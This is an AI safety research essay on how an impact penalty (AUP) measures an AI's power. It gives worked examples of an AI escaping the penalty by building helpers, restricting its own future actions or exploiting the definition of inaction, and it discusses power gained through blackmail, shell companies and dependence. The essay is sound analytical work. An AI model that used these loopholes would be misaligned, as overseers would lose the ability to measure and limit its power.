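| What the AI pays for | Can a helper neutralize the penalty under the one-step baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
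| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
| Its own loss of ability | Yes | No |
| Its own gain in ability | Yes | Mostly |

Krakovna objected that the one-step version was not worth analyzing because it misses every delayed effect, with or without a helper. The longer comparison described earlier, in which the AI acts and then idles for several steps, is meant to catch those effects. If the helper presses the red button three turns later, only one of the two simulated futures includes that press.

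Armstrong replied that the longer comparison in effect turns the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the AI creates the helper. This restores the limit on what the helper does, but not on what it could do. The limit also holds only if the AI idles in the simulation. If designers have the AI follow some other policy in the simulation, the helper can behave well whenever the AI follows that policy and do as it likes once the AI idles.

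Krakovna then suggested choosing auxiliary rewards so that any helper would collect at least one of them. One could, for example, reward every state except the one that existed before the helper. Creating a helper would then always bring some penalty, without anyone having to define what a helper is. Armstrong answered that the size of the penalty matters, because designers will set its weight low enough to permit some useful action. An AI that builds a helper is penalized only during construction, and that penalty may be smaller than the penalty for any safe way of being useful.

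Krakovna granted that the AI could benefit from the change of baseline itself. Under the longer comparison, an AI driving along a winding road may be penalized each time it turns the wheel, because idling would mean a crash. An inaction baseline avoids these repeated penalties. She regarded the repeated penalties as a general flaw of the longer comparison that needed fixing.

### Restricting one's own future actions

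Armstrong's broader conclusion doesn't depend on helpers. The penalty measures what the AI could do from now on, so the AI can lower it by restricting its own future actions. In the button grid, an AI that can block itself from turning while it walks can go straight down the short corridor. It passes next to the red button but can't turn toward it, so its attainable utility for red doesn't rise.

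Another of Armstrong's grids puts a price on this, with the stepwise baseline and the absolute value. The blue button pays r, and the auxiliary goal pays p for reaching the red button. The AI starts 7 steps from red and has three options:

- It can walk directly to the blue button in 8 steps, passing within 3 steps of red. Its total score is rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷).
- It can take a detour of 46 steps that leads up to 30 steps away from red. It pays for moving away and for coming back, so its score is rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).
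- It can block itself from moving south for n turns, which puts red out of reach for that long, and then walk directly to blue. It pays once, and its score is rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³).

With γ = 0.9, r = 1, p = 0.8 and n = 40, the direct walk scores 0.03, the detour −0.69 and the block 0.06, so the AI blocks itself. This advantage depends on the numbers, and with γ = 0.99 the direct walk without the block scores higher. Still, the AI gives up very little by blocking itself, since it never intended to go south, even though the measurement assumes it would.

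A helper is a particularly flexible way to do the same thing, because its response rule can restrict the AI in some hypothetical situations and not in others.

### Turner's repair

Turner had noticed a similar trick. If an AI's power is measured by its ability to survive, the AI could build a machine that detects when the AI is trying to survive and then holds its chances of survival at their original level. The AI could then gain any amount of power over people without changing its measured power.

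His repair, also from 2020, is to use the AI's own task reward R as the only auxiliary reward. The tricks so far all exploit a gap between the goal the AI pursues and the goal that measures its power. With one reward in both roles, that gap disappears. Let V_R(s) be the most task reward the AI could collect from state s, and V_AUP(s) the most it could collect after the penalty. The penalty only subtracts, so

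$$V_{\text{AUP}}(s)\le V_R(s)$$

A helper that keeps the penalty at zero by keeping V_R low also limits the reward the AI can earn. If the helper instead works on the task, the AI can collect the reward by waiting, so the helper's work raises V_R and counts as the AI's own power. An AI that wants the task done therefore seems to have no reason to build either kind of helper.

Turner made several further changes and arrived at this objective:

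$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid\varnothing],\;0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here s′ is the next state, and 𝔼 denotes the value the AI expects. The numerator excludes the AI's immediate reward and counts only improvements in its later prospects. The AI can therefore do its job and use up one-off opportunities without incurring a penalty. The denominator is what the AI would lose by pausing for one step. If a pause makes little difference, the numerator and the denominator are both small, and the penalty doesn't vanish.

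The new formula helps with the office manager who will still be at her desk tomorrow, for whom the original fraction was only about 0.004. If her help is worth 10 to the AI's task now and 9.96 one step later, the new formula divides the difference of 0.04 by a second quantity, also 0.04, and gives about 1.

Turner checked the new formula in the off-switch grid. With one-step AUP, the agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while with the new formula it did so only up to 0.125. Krakovna considered one grid far too little evidence.

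The repair fails in one case. Turner credits a reader named Ofer with spotting the problem, and Armstrong worked through a version in which the AI needs N turns to build a helper that will pursue R very effectively. The AI programs the helper so that, if the helper is finished on turn N, it holds the AI back for one turn and then starts work. If the helper is finished on turn N + 1, it starts work at once.

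Suppose the helper's work is worth 10 from the moment it starts, γ is 0.9 and N is 3. If the AI keeps building, the helper is finished on turn 3, wastes a turn and starts on turn 4. If the AI pauses once, the helper is finished on turn 4 and starts immediately. The AI's expected value is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 either way. Because building and pausing leave the AI equally able to achieve its task, it incurs no penalty during construction. Afterward it stands still and again incurs no penalty. Avoiding the penalty delays the helper's work by one turn, which reduces the value of that work from 7.29 to 6.56.

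The repair had removed the gap between the two goals, and this trick exploits the definition of inaction instead. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that AUP fails if an agent can add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so. The problem had survived all his other changes, which he took as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder than the rest. Earlier objections that people had called fatal turned out to be fixable.

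The repair also has drawbacks. Krakovna argued that the AI's task reward is usually a poor stand-in for what people value, since otherwise nobody would need a penalty. An AI that earns reward by designing new viruses would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. She also expected that, depending on λ, the AI would either do nothing or just maximize its reward.

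Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that an agent could pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips this month but may not expand capacity or upgrade the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or use propaganda to get other people to hand over their paperclips. Turner called these good questions and accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations, but he still thought the equations had a sound idea behind them.

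### Helpers that are easy to stop

Armstrong's penalty on gains rewards an AI for building helpers that it can't direct. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) expects a different kind of penalty to have nearly the opposite effect. He designs agents whose goals people can replace through an input terminal. He makes such an agent plan as though no update will come so that it won't resist one, but this also makes it neglect abilities that its current goal doesn't require.

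In Holtman's simulation, an agent builds petrol cars until people tell it to build electric ones. Unless it does maintenance on step 3, its equipment for electric cars breaks on step 10. The agent skips the maintenance and later has nothing to do. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the value the agent could get from making electric cars falls below 5. With this penalty, the agent does the maintenance. A more general version adds a similar penalty for each of many possible goals.

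Holtman expects that when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, such penalties will lead an agent to build only helpers it can easily stop or redirect. A helper that refuses to stop ties up machines and materials the agent might need for another goal. Similarly, the robot that gave away its legs keeps its ability to reach the red button only if its helper obeys it.

A penalty on lost flexibility therefore encourages the AI to keep control, while a penalty on gained power encourages it to give control up. AUP combines the two, which is why Armstrong's AI ends up with a helper that is slow to obey. Designers could drop the penalty on gains to get helpers that are easier to stop, but then nothing in the objective would limit how much power the AI and its helpers accumulate. The AI's ability to stop a helper also protects people only to the extent that they can stop the AI.

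Holtman expects this but has not proved it. He considers the mathematics of creating and controlling helpers largely open, partly because models with many agents in one world become complex. He also notes that in some competitive situations, building an unstoppable helper can be the winning move.

Later work directly requires helpers to be controllable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) penalizes an AI for creating agents that don't accept correction or don't pass that property on to agents they create. It assumes a known list of actions that create such agents, and suggests that, for now, designers could approximate the list by including only the training of a neural network on a goal that resists correction. That approximation would miss an ordinary script that the AI writes.

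Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five objectives in strict order of priority. A version of AUP comes fourth, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth. He proves a bound on the probability that such an AI violates its safety properties, including when it creates further agents. In the single-step version, the auxiliary functions score the state of the world, for example whether the off-switch works. A broken switch lowers that score no matter who broke it, so the measure is closer to twenty billion questions than to a measure of the AI's own power.

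In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman considers penalizing an AI directly for creating helpers that can't be stopped. This would require definitions of "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible, which he shows is hard with an example. An AI starts and subsidizes a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which the AI uses in its cars. If someone presses the AI's stop button, it will probably end the subsidies. It is unclear whether the AI may also disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point, so that stopping would cover only what the AI owns.

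## Applying the result to people, organizations, infrastructure and software

The members of Holtman's hobby club already enjoyed building petrol engines, and the AI only adds money. Armstrong's inequalities still apply to them, because σ, the helper's response rule, can describe anyone or anything that reacts to the AI. But Armstrong's robot writes σ itself, whereas a hobbyist, a cleaning firm or a road already has a response rule, which the AI has to use as it is or find a way to change.

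### One firm with four response rules

The figures in this example are invented. An AI can reach 2 units of an auxiliary goal by itself, and it helps build a firm that could reach 10. The AI's measured power is the larger of what it can reach alone and what it can get from the firm. The baseline is a world in which the AI did nothing and nobody built the firm. The example ignores any loss from delay.

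| How the firm responds | What the AI can reach | Rise in measured power | Rise in joint power |
|---|---|---|---|
| It obeys any request | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| It takes no requests and works only on the AI's task | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| It grants one auxiliary request in four | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| It grants only requests that serve the AI's task | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If the firm grants one request in four and the AI uses its own 2 units after a refusal, the AI can expect 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 units.

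Joint power rises from 2 to 10 in every row because it is calculated as if both the AI and the firm would pursue the goal, while measured power is calculated as if only the AI would. A reader of *Appendix* suggested that Armstrong's problem arises because the agent imagines changing its own goals but treats the helper's behavior as known, and Armstrong agreed that this was part of the cause.

A firm that grants only task-related requests is very useful to the AI and incurs no penalty. The AI can have the firm open a second warehouse or replace its manager, as long as this helps with the task. Armstrong's robot escaped the penalty on gains by giving up control of its helper, whereas this AI gives up only the ability to use the firm for goals it doesn't have.

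The rise of 2 holds only if a refusal is final. If the firm decides afresh each time, the AI can ask again. It can then expect 5.5 units with two attempts and about 9.5 with ten, nearly as many as from an obedient firm. The average rise is also 2 if the firm will always help with one of four auxiliary goals and never with the others. Measured power then rises by 8 for that goal and not at all for the rest, so designers who happened to leave that goal out of their sample would measure no rise.

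Now suppose the designers adopt Turner's repair and use the AI's own reward as the only auxiliary reward. The task is worth 2 if the AI works alone and 10 if the firm works on it. The firm that takes no requests does the task anyway, so the AI can collect 10 by waiting. With the firm that grants task-related requests, the AI can collect 10 by asking. In both cases, the AI's measured power now rises by 8 instead of 0.

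This measure counts only the capacity that the task can use. If the customer wants just 3 units, measured power rises by 1. The measure leaves out the rest of the firm's capacity, even though it could serve another purpose later.

### People

Even a very persuasive AI doesn't write an office manager's response rule. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, examined a strict version of this idea using a logic of "seeing to it that", where an agent sees to something only if its own choice guarantees it. In that sense, one agent cannot see to it that another agent sees to something, although people often talk this way. If the AI's choice had guaranteed a payment, the manager would have had no choice left to make about it. Belnap and Perloff describe how people do influence each other in terms of forced choices, obligations and probabilities.

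An AI could work through people, organizations, infrastructure or software. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists forms that unintended power-seeking might take. Some are technical, such as hacking or making backup copies. Many involve people. An AI might get humans to do things for it, make them more reliant on it, manipulate politics, or weaken the institutions that could respond to it. Carlsmith names payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI might control human labor. These methods produce different response rules, so an own-power penalty treats them differently.

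A freelancer who works for money will do most things if the AI pays enough, so within the AI's budget she resembles the firm that obeys any request. But an AI with money could already have hired her or someone like her, so its measured power has included her labor since it got the money. The penalty therefore applies mainly when the AI acquires money. Hiring her may even lower its measured power, because the AI can no longer spend her fee on anything else.

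A promise can get the same help without any money up front. Someone who believes the AI will make her rich or cure her illness may do almost anything it asks, so winning her trust counts as new power. Similarly, an AI that obtains compromising documents can use blackmail to demand help with nearly any goal, so its measured power jumps as soon as it has them.

With persuasion, the result depends on what the person comes to believe. If she becomes loyal to the AI, she will help with whatever it wants, and on the firm's figures the AI's measured power rises by 8. If she is convinced only that its project is right, the rise is 0. The penalty is therefore heaviest for blackmail and lightest for sincere conviction. This ranking is a poor measure of power, because a convinced supporter needs little supervision and destroying a file won't release her as it could a blackmail victim. It may still be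 reasonable as a judgment about how to treat people.

People, and often the organizations they run, also differ from the firm in the example because they already exist. Suppose the firm had already existed, able to reach 10 but indifferent to the AI, and the AI persuades its owner to support the project. Measured power for the auxiliary goal stays at 2 and joint power stays at 10, even though the whole firm now works on the AI's task. Joint power doesn't change because it never depended on what the owner wanted. Only measuring power with the AI's own reward would show a rise.

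Sometimes the AI doesn't need to persuade anyone. Carlsmith notes that an agent has reasons to increase the resources and abilities of other agents whose objectives are close enough to its own, and that an AI might empower actors such as political parties, corporations and dictators. If a candidate already wants what the AI wants, the AI can help her win and then leave her alone. Because she doesn't take requests from the AI, the penalty doesn't count her power for most auxiliary goals.

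All of these figures depend on how well the AI predicts people. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that the manager would help with an auxiliary goal, its measured power rises by 2, whatever she would really do. An AI that underestimates its own persuasiveness therefore incurs too small a penalty. Later evidence may not correct this, because the stepwise baseline compares only the value of acting with the value of waiting. If the manager later mentions that she'd be happy to help with anything, the news raises both values by the same amount and adds no penalty.

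### Organizations

An organization's response rule is partly written down. A contract specifies what a cleaning firm must do, and a charter specifies what a foundation may spend its money on. The rest depends on managers' judgment and staff habits. An AI can usually predict what an organization will do under its written terms better than it can predict any one employee, since a cleaning firm will send someone else if a cleaner is ill. When the written terms don't cover a situation, the AI has to guess what a manager would agree to, and new owners may decide differently.

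The penalty depends heavily on the wording of the contract or charter. If the contract obliges the cleaning firm to do other jobs on request, the AI can use it for many auxiliary goals, and its measured power may rise by 8. Without that clause, the rise may be 0, even though the firm has the same staff and vans. A foundation whose charter commits it to the AI's task takes no requests from anyone, so it may add 0 to the AI's measured power however large its endowment. Its trustees would still have to follow the charter after someone switched the AI off.

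A contract can also affect the measurement even if nobody uses it. In *Appendix*, Armstrong's AI is in a corridor lined with special squares. Any robot that steps on one permanently gains the ability to teleport. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to, and the AI starts two moves from the nearest special square. It builds a helper, which goes to the square and gains the ability to teleport. The helper commits to putting the AI on the red button within two turns if the AI ever asks, and then takes the AI apart. The AI never asks, but because it could, its measured power stays about the same even though the helper can now go anywhere.

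An ordinary commercial arrangement could have the same effect. An AI that can make one delivery a day might hand its trucks to a haulage company and keep the right to one delivery a day. The AI's attainable utility hardly changes for any auxiliary goal that involves deliveries, but the company can use the trucks to expand as much as it likes.

Armstrong explained in the comments that his helper has the same objective as the AI, including the penalty, which still refers to the original AI rather than to the helper. An organization could end up with a similar mandate without anyone intending harm. If a board tells a company to pursue the AI's task and make sure the AI doesn't gain power, the company can satisfy both instructions by growing.

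Carlsmith counts corporations and nations as human because people are a central part of them, though he doesn't think this makes them harmless. He argues that human organizations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not be. An accountant may refuse an instruction, and a driver may tell a journalist about it. These possibilities are part of the organization's response rule, and the AI didn't choose them. Such refusals and leaks become less likely as software replaces staff, even if the contract and the company's name stay the same.

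He also mentions that an AI might hide its activities behind a shell company. An own-power penalty handles this well, at least for a planner that computes the penalty honestly. A shell company does whatever the AI asks, so measured power rises by the full 8. This holds even if no human knows who controls the company, because the calculation uses the AI's own model of the world. Lobbying is harder to catch. A regulator who relaxes a rule that hindered the task doesn't take orders from the AI, and the penalty counts the change only if the old rule also hindered some auxiliary goal.

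### Infrastructure

A road's response rule consists of physical facts, such as its width and surface, and any conditions the owner sets. The AI can predict the physical part very well. If the AI gets the council to widen the road to a warehouse, and this cuts the trip from 8 turns to 4, then at γ = 0.9 its attainable utility for any goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival rises from 0.43 to 0.66. The penalty includes this increase even though the AI doesn't own the road.

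General-purpose infrastructure is therefore the easiest of the four holders to measure, as long as the AI has access. A conveyor belt that can carry only one kind of part from the AI's supplier to its factory may help the task just as much as the wider road, but it does nothing for most auxiliary goals. An AI under this penalty therefore has a reason to prefer the conveyor belt, which is unfortunate because the road would also have helped others, such as the bakery next door.

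The same machines can add different amounts to an AI's measured power, depending on the access rules and whether the AI expects them to be enforced. Carlsmith points out that additional computing power would be useful to an AI, which might rent it, buy it or hack into it. If a data center rents machines to the AI for any use, they count in full. If the terms allow only work on the AI's task, the machines count for nothing toward auxiliary goals, as long as the AI expects the owner to enforce the terms. If the AI expects to get around the terms, its measured power includes what it could do by breaking them.

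The owner is in effect a second holder, with a response rule like those of people and organizations. Carlsmith expects automated factories, laboratories and vehicles to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human labor, and he thinks much more infrastructure may be automated by the time very capable systems exist. Each factory worker replaced by automation is one fewer person who could refuse an order. If the AI can give the factory orders, automation therefore raises its measured power. If the factory runs only the AI's production line, the penalty may not change, even though the line has become more dependable.

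### Software and the boulder

A program's code, inputs, permissions and any later changes determine its response rule. The AI can predict a short program almost perfectly. If the AI can call a program for many purposes, that program's abilities count as the AI's own. A macro that only reorders stock every night may not affect any auxiliary goal. It will also keep ordering stock after someone switches the AI off, but those later orders don't count if survival is the measure.

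Software can also follow response rules that no person would have. Armstrong's helper stays still until it sees that the AI is not pursuing the auxiliary goal. In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a reader objected that this is circular, because the helper's behavior depends on which action is best for that goal, which in turn depends on the helper's behavior. Armstrong answered that the AI knows how the helper will react because it programmed the helper, and that the helper could run the same calculation. The AI could even let the helper read its mind. A simpler rule would also work, in which the helper gets out of the way whenever the AI starts moving.

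Turner accepted this kind of programming as valid but wanted to state explicitly that it expands what the AI can do. The AI can now make requests and install rules that depend on everything that has happened so far. People already take requests, but nobody could make an office manager hold the AI's power at its old level whenever the AI might pursue some other goal and help it freely the rest of the time. Armstrong's most elaborate escapes therefore apply much more to software than to people. The simpler escape, in which the holder helps with the task and ignores everything else, applies to both.

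Joint power is hard to calculate for software because, as with Armstrong's rolling boulder, it is unclear what the software could have done. If the boulder's momentum and a machine's program are fixed, neither object has any options, so joint power is no greater than what the AI could already achieve with the object around. If they can vary, the boulder could have gone wherever a different push would have sent it, and the machine could have done anything its motors allow.

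The stock macro has the same ambiguity. With its code held fixed, it adds nothing to joint power for an auxiliary goal unrelated to stock. If the code may change, the macro could have been any program that runs on the company's computer with the same permissions, including one that empties the company's account. Even a twenty-line macro might then add enormously to joint power.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat available actions mathematically in a way that makes this dependence explicit. They start with an agent that can freely choose from a set of actions, then study how the set changes at different levels of description and how the actions of several agents combine when they work together. The macro can do only one thing when it is described as a running process, but it belongs to a larger agent with many options when it is described as a file that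 the purchasing department can edit. Designers can use the mathematics to relate the two descriptions, but they still have to pick one before they can compute a penalty.

For people, designers can start from a rough convention. Asking what the office manager could have done usually means asking what she would have been able to do if she had decided to. The convention is less clear when she is under threat or bound by a contract. There is no corresponding convention for a boulder, because a boulder never decides anything.

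### Holtman and Turner on people and built helpers

In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Holtman suggested that the penalty has a loophole because it doesn't distinguish between humans and helpers that the AI has built. He thought the loophole came mainly from the comparison with doing nothing. But if designers deleted that comparison, so that the penalty covered all of the AI's attainable utility instead of the change in it, the AI would have an incentive to stop any human from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal.

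Turner replied that, if the AI can observe the whole state of the world, the change would only stop people from actually pursuing the goal. If it can't, he thought the idea seemed decent. He didn't explain why, but he may have been thinking of auxiliary rewards that depend on what the AI observes, which people elsewhere would rarely affect.

The firm's figures support part of each argument. Without the baseline, the AI is penalized for 10 whenever it could get 10. If an independent firm already pursues the auxiliary goal, the AI could get 10 by waiting, so shutting the firm down would reduce its penalty by 8. If the firm could pursue the goal but doesn't, and ignores the AI's requests, shutting it down wouldn't reduce the penalty. This is Turner's point, and it shows that Holtman's warning about capable people is too broad. But Turner overlooked the firm that isn't pursuing the goal now but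 would if the AI asked. Shutting that firm down would also reduce the penalty by 8, so the AI would have a reason to act against people simply because they are willing to help it.

Holtman was therefore right that designers can't just remove the baseline. The original formula penalizes the AI for closing a cooperative firm, because the closure lowers the AI's own attainable utility from 10 to 2. Without that penalty, trained agents might well learn to disable others. Carlsmith describes simulated games of hide and seek in which OpenAI rewarded one team for staying out of sight. The hiders had no obvious use for the ramps, but the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defenses. The hiders learned to grab the ramps first and lock them away.

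Holtman also gave an example about blame, in which Alice and Bob's son, Carl, walks around and breaks a vase. People use a complicated web of rules to decide who is responsible, based on many factors, including Carl's age. Holtman expected that a robust penalty for complex environments would also have to be complex and use specific facts about those environments. Turner disagreed, saying there was already evidence that simple measures scale well, and called responsibility a red herring.

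Turner is right about blame, since the AI's own loss of ability is the same whoever broke the vase. His appeal to scaling is weaker, because the results he and his co-authors published from large Game of Life levels concern damage to patterns of cells. They don't cover what happens when another agent will take requests or carry on the AI's work.

Carl's age also matters because a toddler, a ten-year-old and an adult respond to their parents differently, and the parents can predict some of them better than others. In the firm example, such differences in response rules determine whether measured power rises by 8 or by 0, regardless of who deserves blame. Holtman's example therefore identifies something that a measure of transferred capacity needs, though he presents it as a matter of accountability.

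Turner's preference for simple measures holds up better than this might suggest. Using the AI's own reward as the measure detects both firms that the random auxiliary goal missed, and no one has to specify who counts as an agent. But it doesn't distinguish a hired supplier from a captured one. Turner had also conceded, in the comments on *Appendix*, that an agent can make its measured power stop tracking what it can actually do, which he called the main open challenge for impact measurement.

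### Help and transfer in the same act

The AI, whose task is to get the staff paid on time, teaches the office manager to run the payroll. The lessons are ordinary help, since she learns something useful and the company can now pay people even if someone switches the AI off. They also transfer capacity, because someone other than the AI can now get its task done. Neither description implies that the AI has deceived anyone.

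An own-power penalty doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. Suppose an AI teaches a company employee a new skill. If she follows the company's rules and makes no payments just because the AI asks, her skill adds nothing to the AI's measured power for most auxiliary goals. The same is true if the AI has won her over to its task alone, even against the company's interests. But if she is a friendly colleague who would occasionally do the AI a favor, its measured power goes up, and the penalty would discourage the AI from teaching her.

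A penalty on joint power has a different fault. Her lessons raise what she and the AI could achieve together whether she is independent, friendly or captured, so the AI is penalized for all successful teaching and would do best if its students learned nothing. Using the AI's own reward as the measure doesn't distinguish the three cases either, because the AI is rewarded when the payroll runs on time, and that becomes more likely in all of them.

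The own-power penalty does help with the narrower problem of people depending on the AI. The AI could give the manager a payroll program that only it can repair, instead of teaching her. She would get the payroll done just as fast, but she would need the AI every time the tax rules changed, and it could ask for favors in return. That leverage would help with many auxiliary goals, so it would count as power. Carlsmith's list includes increasing human reliance on an AI, and here the penalty gives the AI a reason to teach the manager instead.

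Carlsmith's criterion depends on intentions. He is concerned with active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers didn't intend, which arise from problems with the AI's objectives. By that standard, the payroll lessons are harmless if the designers wanted the AI to train staff and it does so for that reason. They would count as power-seeking if the AI gave them to keep its project going after a shutdown that it expected and its designers wanted. Attainable utility doesn't measure why the AI acted. Carlsmith adds that an AI's main route to power could be largely peaceful, such as providing valuable goods and services, so looking for harmful methods may not reveal power-seeking.

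Watching the manager at work may not reveal her response rule either. As long as she, the company and the AI all want the same payments made, she will make them whether she is following the company's rules, doing the AI a favor or carrying out its project. The difference will show only when the company asks for one thing and the AI wants another, which could be months after the lessons.

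## Ways to attribute power across agent boundaries

An own-power penalty assigns a number only to the AI. Researchers in game theory, causal analysis, computer security and corporate finance have tried to assign one to everyone involved. Some of their measures divide credit for a result among the parties, some trace how one party's action changes another's behavior, and others add up the permissions or votes that someone can use through other people.

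### Dividing up a joint result

Suppose an AI needs a warehouse to run a delivery service, and firms B and C have identical ones. The service runs only if the AI and at least one of the firms take part. It is worth 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't.

The simplest measure, leave-one-out, removes each participant in turn and records the loss. The AI scores 1 because the service can't run without it. B and C each score 0 because the service can run from the other firm's warehouse, even though it would stop if both firms withdrew.

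A participant's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. In four of the six possible orders here, at least one firm joins before the AI, so the AI's arrival gets the service running. B's arrival does so only in the order AI, B, C, and C's only in the order AI, C, B. The AI's share is therefore 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each.

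Two refinements account for how participants are grouped and connected. The Owen value places participants in groups, and the members of each group join consecutively. If B and C have the same parent company, the AI's share drops to 1/2 because it faces a single supplier. If the AI and B form a group instead, C gets nothing, because it joins either first, when there is no AI, or last, when the service is already running. The Myerson value counts cooperation only between participants connected by communication links. If the AI can reach C only through B, C's warehouse is useless without B, and B's share rises to 1/2.

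| Rule | AI | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Owen, with B and C in one group | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Owen, with the AI and B in one group | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Myerson, with the AI linked to both firms | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Myerson, with the AI linked to C only through B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

These shares describe bargaining positions reasonably well, but they are a poor measure of how much capacity an AI has placed elsewhere. If the AI works with ten interchangeable firms instead of two, its Shapley share rises to 10/11 and the firms' combined share falls from 1/3 to 1/11, even though there are now five times as many warehouses.

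The payroll lessons produce a worse result. Before the lessons, only the AI can run the payroll, so it scores 1 and the office manager scores 0. Afterward either can do it alone, so leave-one-out gives both of them 0 and Shapley gives them 1/2 each. A penalty on the AI's share would reward it for training her, by the same amount whether she follows the company's rules or the AI has won her over. The payroll is still worth 1, so the shares can't show that two parties can now run it.

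### What happens when researchers vary the rules

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, tried these rules on teams of language models. Most teams had four or five specialists running on GPT-5.4, some with an orchestrator that assigned the work. The tasks covered Minecraft crafting, office work, document research and programming. In their framework, measuring an agent's importance requires choosing what happens to the agent, how to weigh the possible groups and which result to score.

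The spread of credit depended heavily on whether agents were removed or replaced. In the crafting teams where all communication went through the orchestrator, removing agents concentrated the credit on a few of them, giving a score of 0.58 on a scale where 1 means equal credit for all. When the researchers kept every role but put a different model behind it, the score was 0.93. A team may be unable to function without an orchestrator and still cope well with a different one. Similarly, an office manager looks indispensable if the job would otherwise go unfilled, but much less so if the company can hire someone else.

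Removing an agent means running the whole team again, so one shortcut is to ask a language model to predict the result. In the crafting tasks, these predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini. An AI whose penalty depended on what would happen without some person or firm would have to make a similar prediction.

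Leave-one-out and Shapley often ranked agents similarly, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the intervention, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The exception was the office tasks, which had the two-firm problem. Two agents had the same job of handling customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. Leave-one-out gave most agents on the team scores near zero, and its correlation with Shapley fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

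The Shapley, Owen and Myerson values were much more closely correlated, at 0.76 to 1. This is partly because Lu and colleagues linked every agent to every other when they calculated the Myerson value in three of the four team structures, which makes it identical to the Shapley value. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases like the one where the AI can reach C only through B.

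Scoring a different result can reverse the ranking of agents. Lu and colleagues tested a medical team of agents, MDTeamGPT, on diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning, and the agents that helped most with one tended to help least with the other. Replacing the model behind the specialist lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, while doing the same for the safety reviewer lowered both scores. Replacing the models behind three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without hurting accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered it by 4.6.

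They also found that a measure works better when it matches the decision. When they could improve only one agent's instructions, choosing the agent by the effect of removing it led to 44.2% success. Choosing it by the effect of better instructions led to 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley. By the same logic, designers who want to know what would survive an AI's shutdown should measure that directly, because a general importance score may mislead them.

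### Effects that pass through someone else

Dividing a result into shares doesn't show how one participant's action influenced another. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) isolates that influence using a simulated hospital, where an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. Suppose the patient does badly after treatment C and would have done better if the AI had suggested treatment E. The reason could be that E is the better treatment, or that suggesting it would have prompted the clinician to step in.

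To tell these apart, they compare what really happened with an artificial case. They work out how the clinician would have behaved if the AI had suggested E. Then they rerun the history with the AI's real actions and the clinician's hypothetical ones, so any change in the outcome comes through the clinician.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, splits the whole effect of an action in two. In one simulated case, the treatment failed, but the model estimated an 82% probability that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Of that 0.82, 0.374 passes through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterward, and 0.446 through changes in the patient's condition.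 The method then uses Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI.

This is close to what the payroll case needs, since it could show how much of an on-time payroll passes through the manager. But it requires a causal model of everyone involved, including the role of chance. Two models can fit the same observations but give different results for what would have happened otherwise, so the researchers add an assumption about how chance enters the model. The calculation also applies to an outcome that occurred, so if the manager could now do far more than run the payroll but hasn't, there is no effect to trace.

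Influence can also take the form of getting in someone's way. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, count how many moves other people lose. Their robots and pedestrians live on a grid, where each can stay put or move up to four squares in any of four directions. For a group G and an affected pedestrian j, the measure is

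$$\text{FeAR}_{G,j}=\frac{n_j(G\text{ stays put})-n_j(\text{actual})}{n_j(G\text{ stays put})}$$

where n_j is the number of moves open to j without a collision. (The original adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the pedestrian would have 10 moves with the group standing still and has 8 as things are, the group scores 0.2.

George and colleagues distinguish several ways of being behind such a loss:

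- An agent has solo influence if it takes away moves by itself.
- Agents have coupled influence if none of them does so alone but together they do. In one scene a robot and a pedestrian block the same two moves of a third person, so removing either one frees nothing.
- An agent has mediated influence if it has no effect alone but adds to someone else's. In another scene, one agent takes away one move, a second takes away none, and together they take away two.

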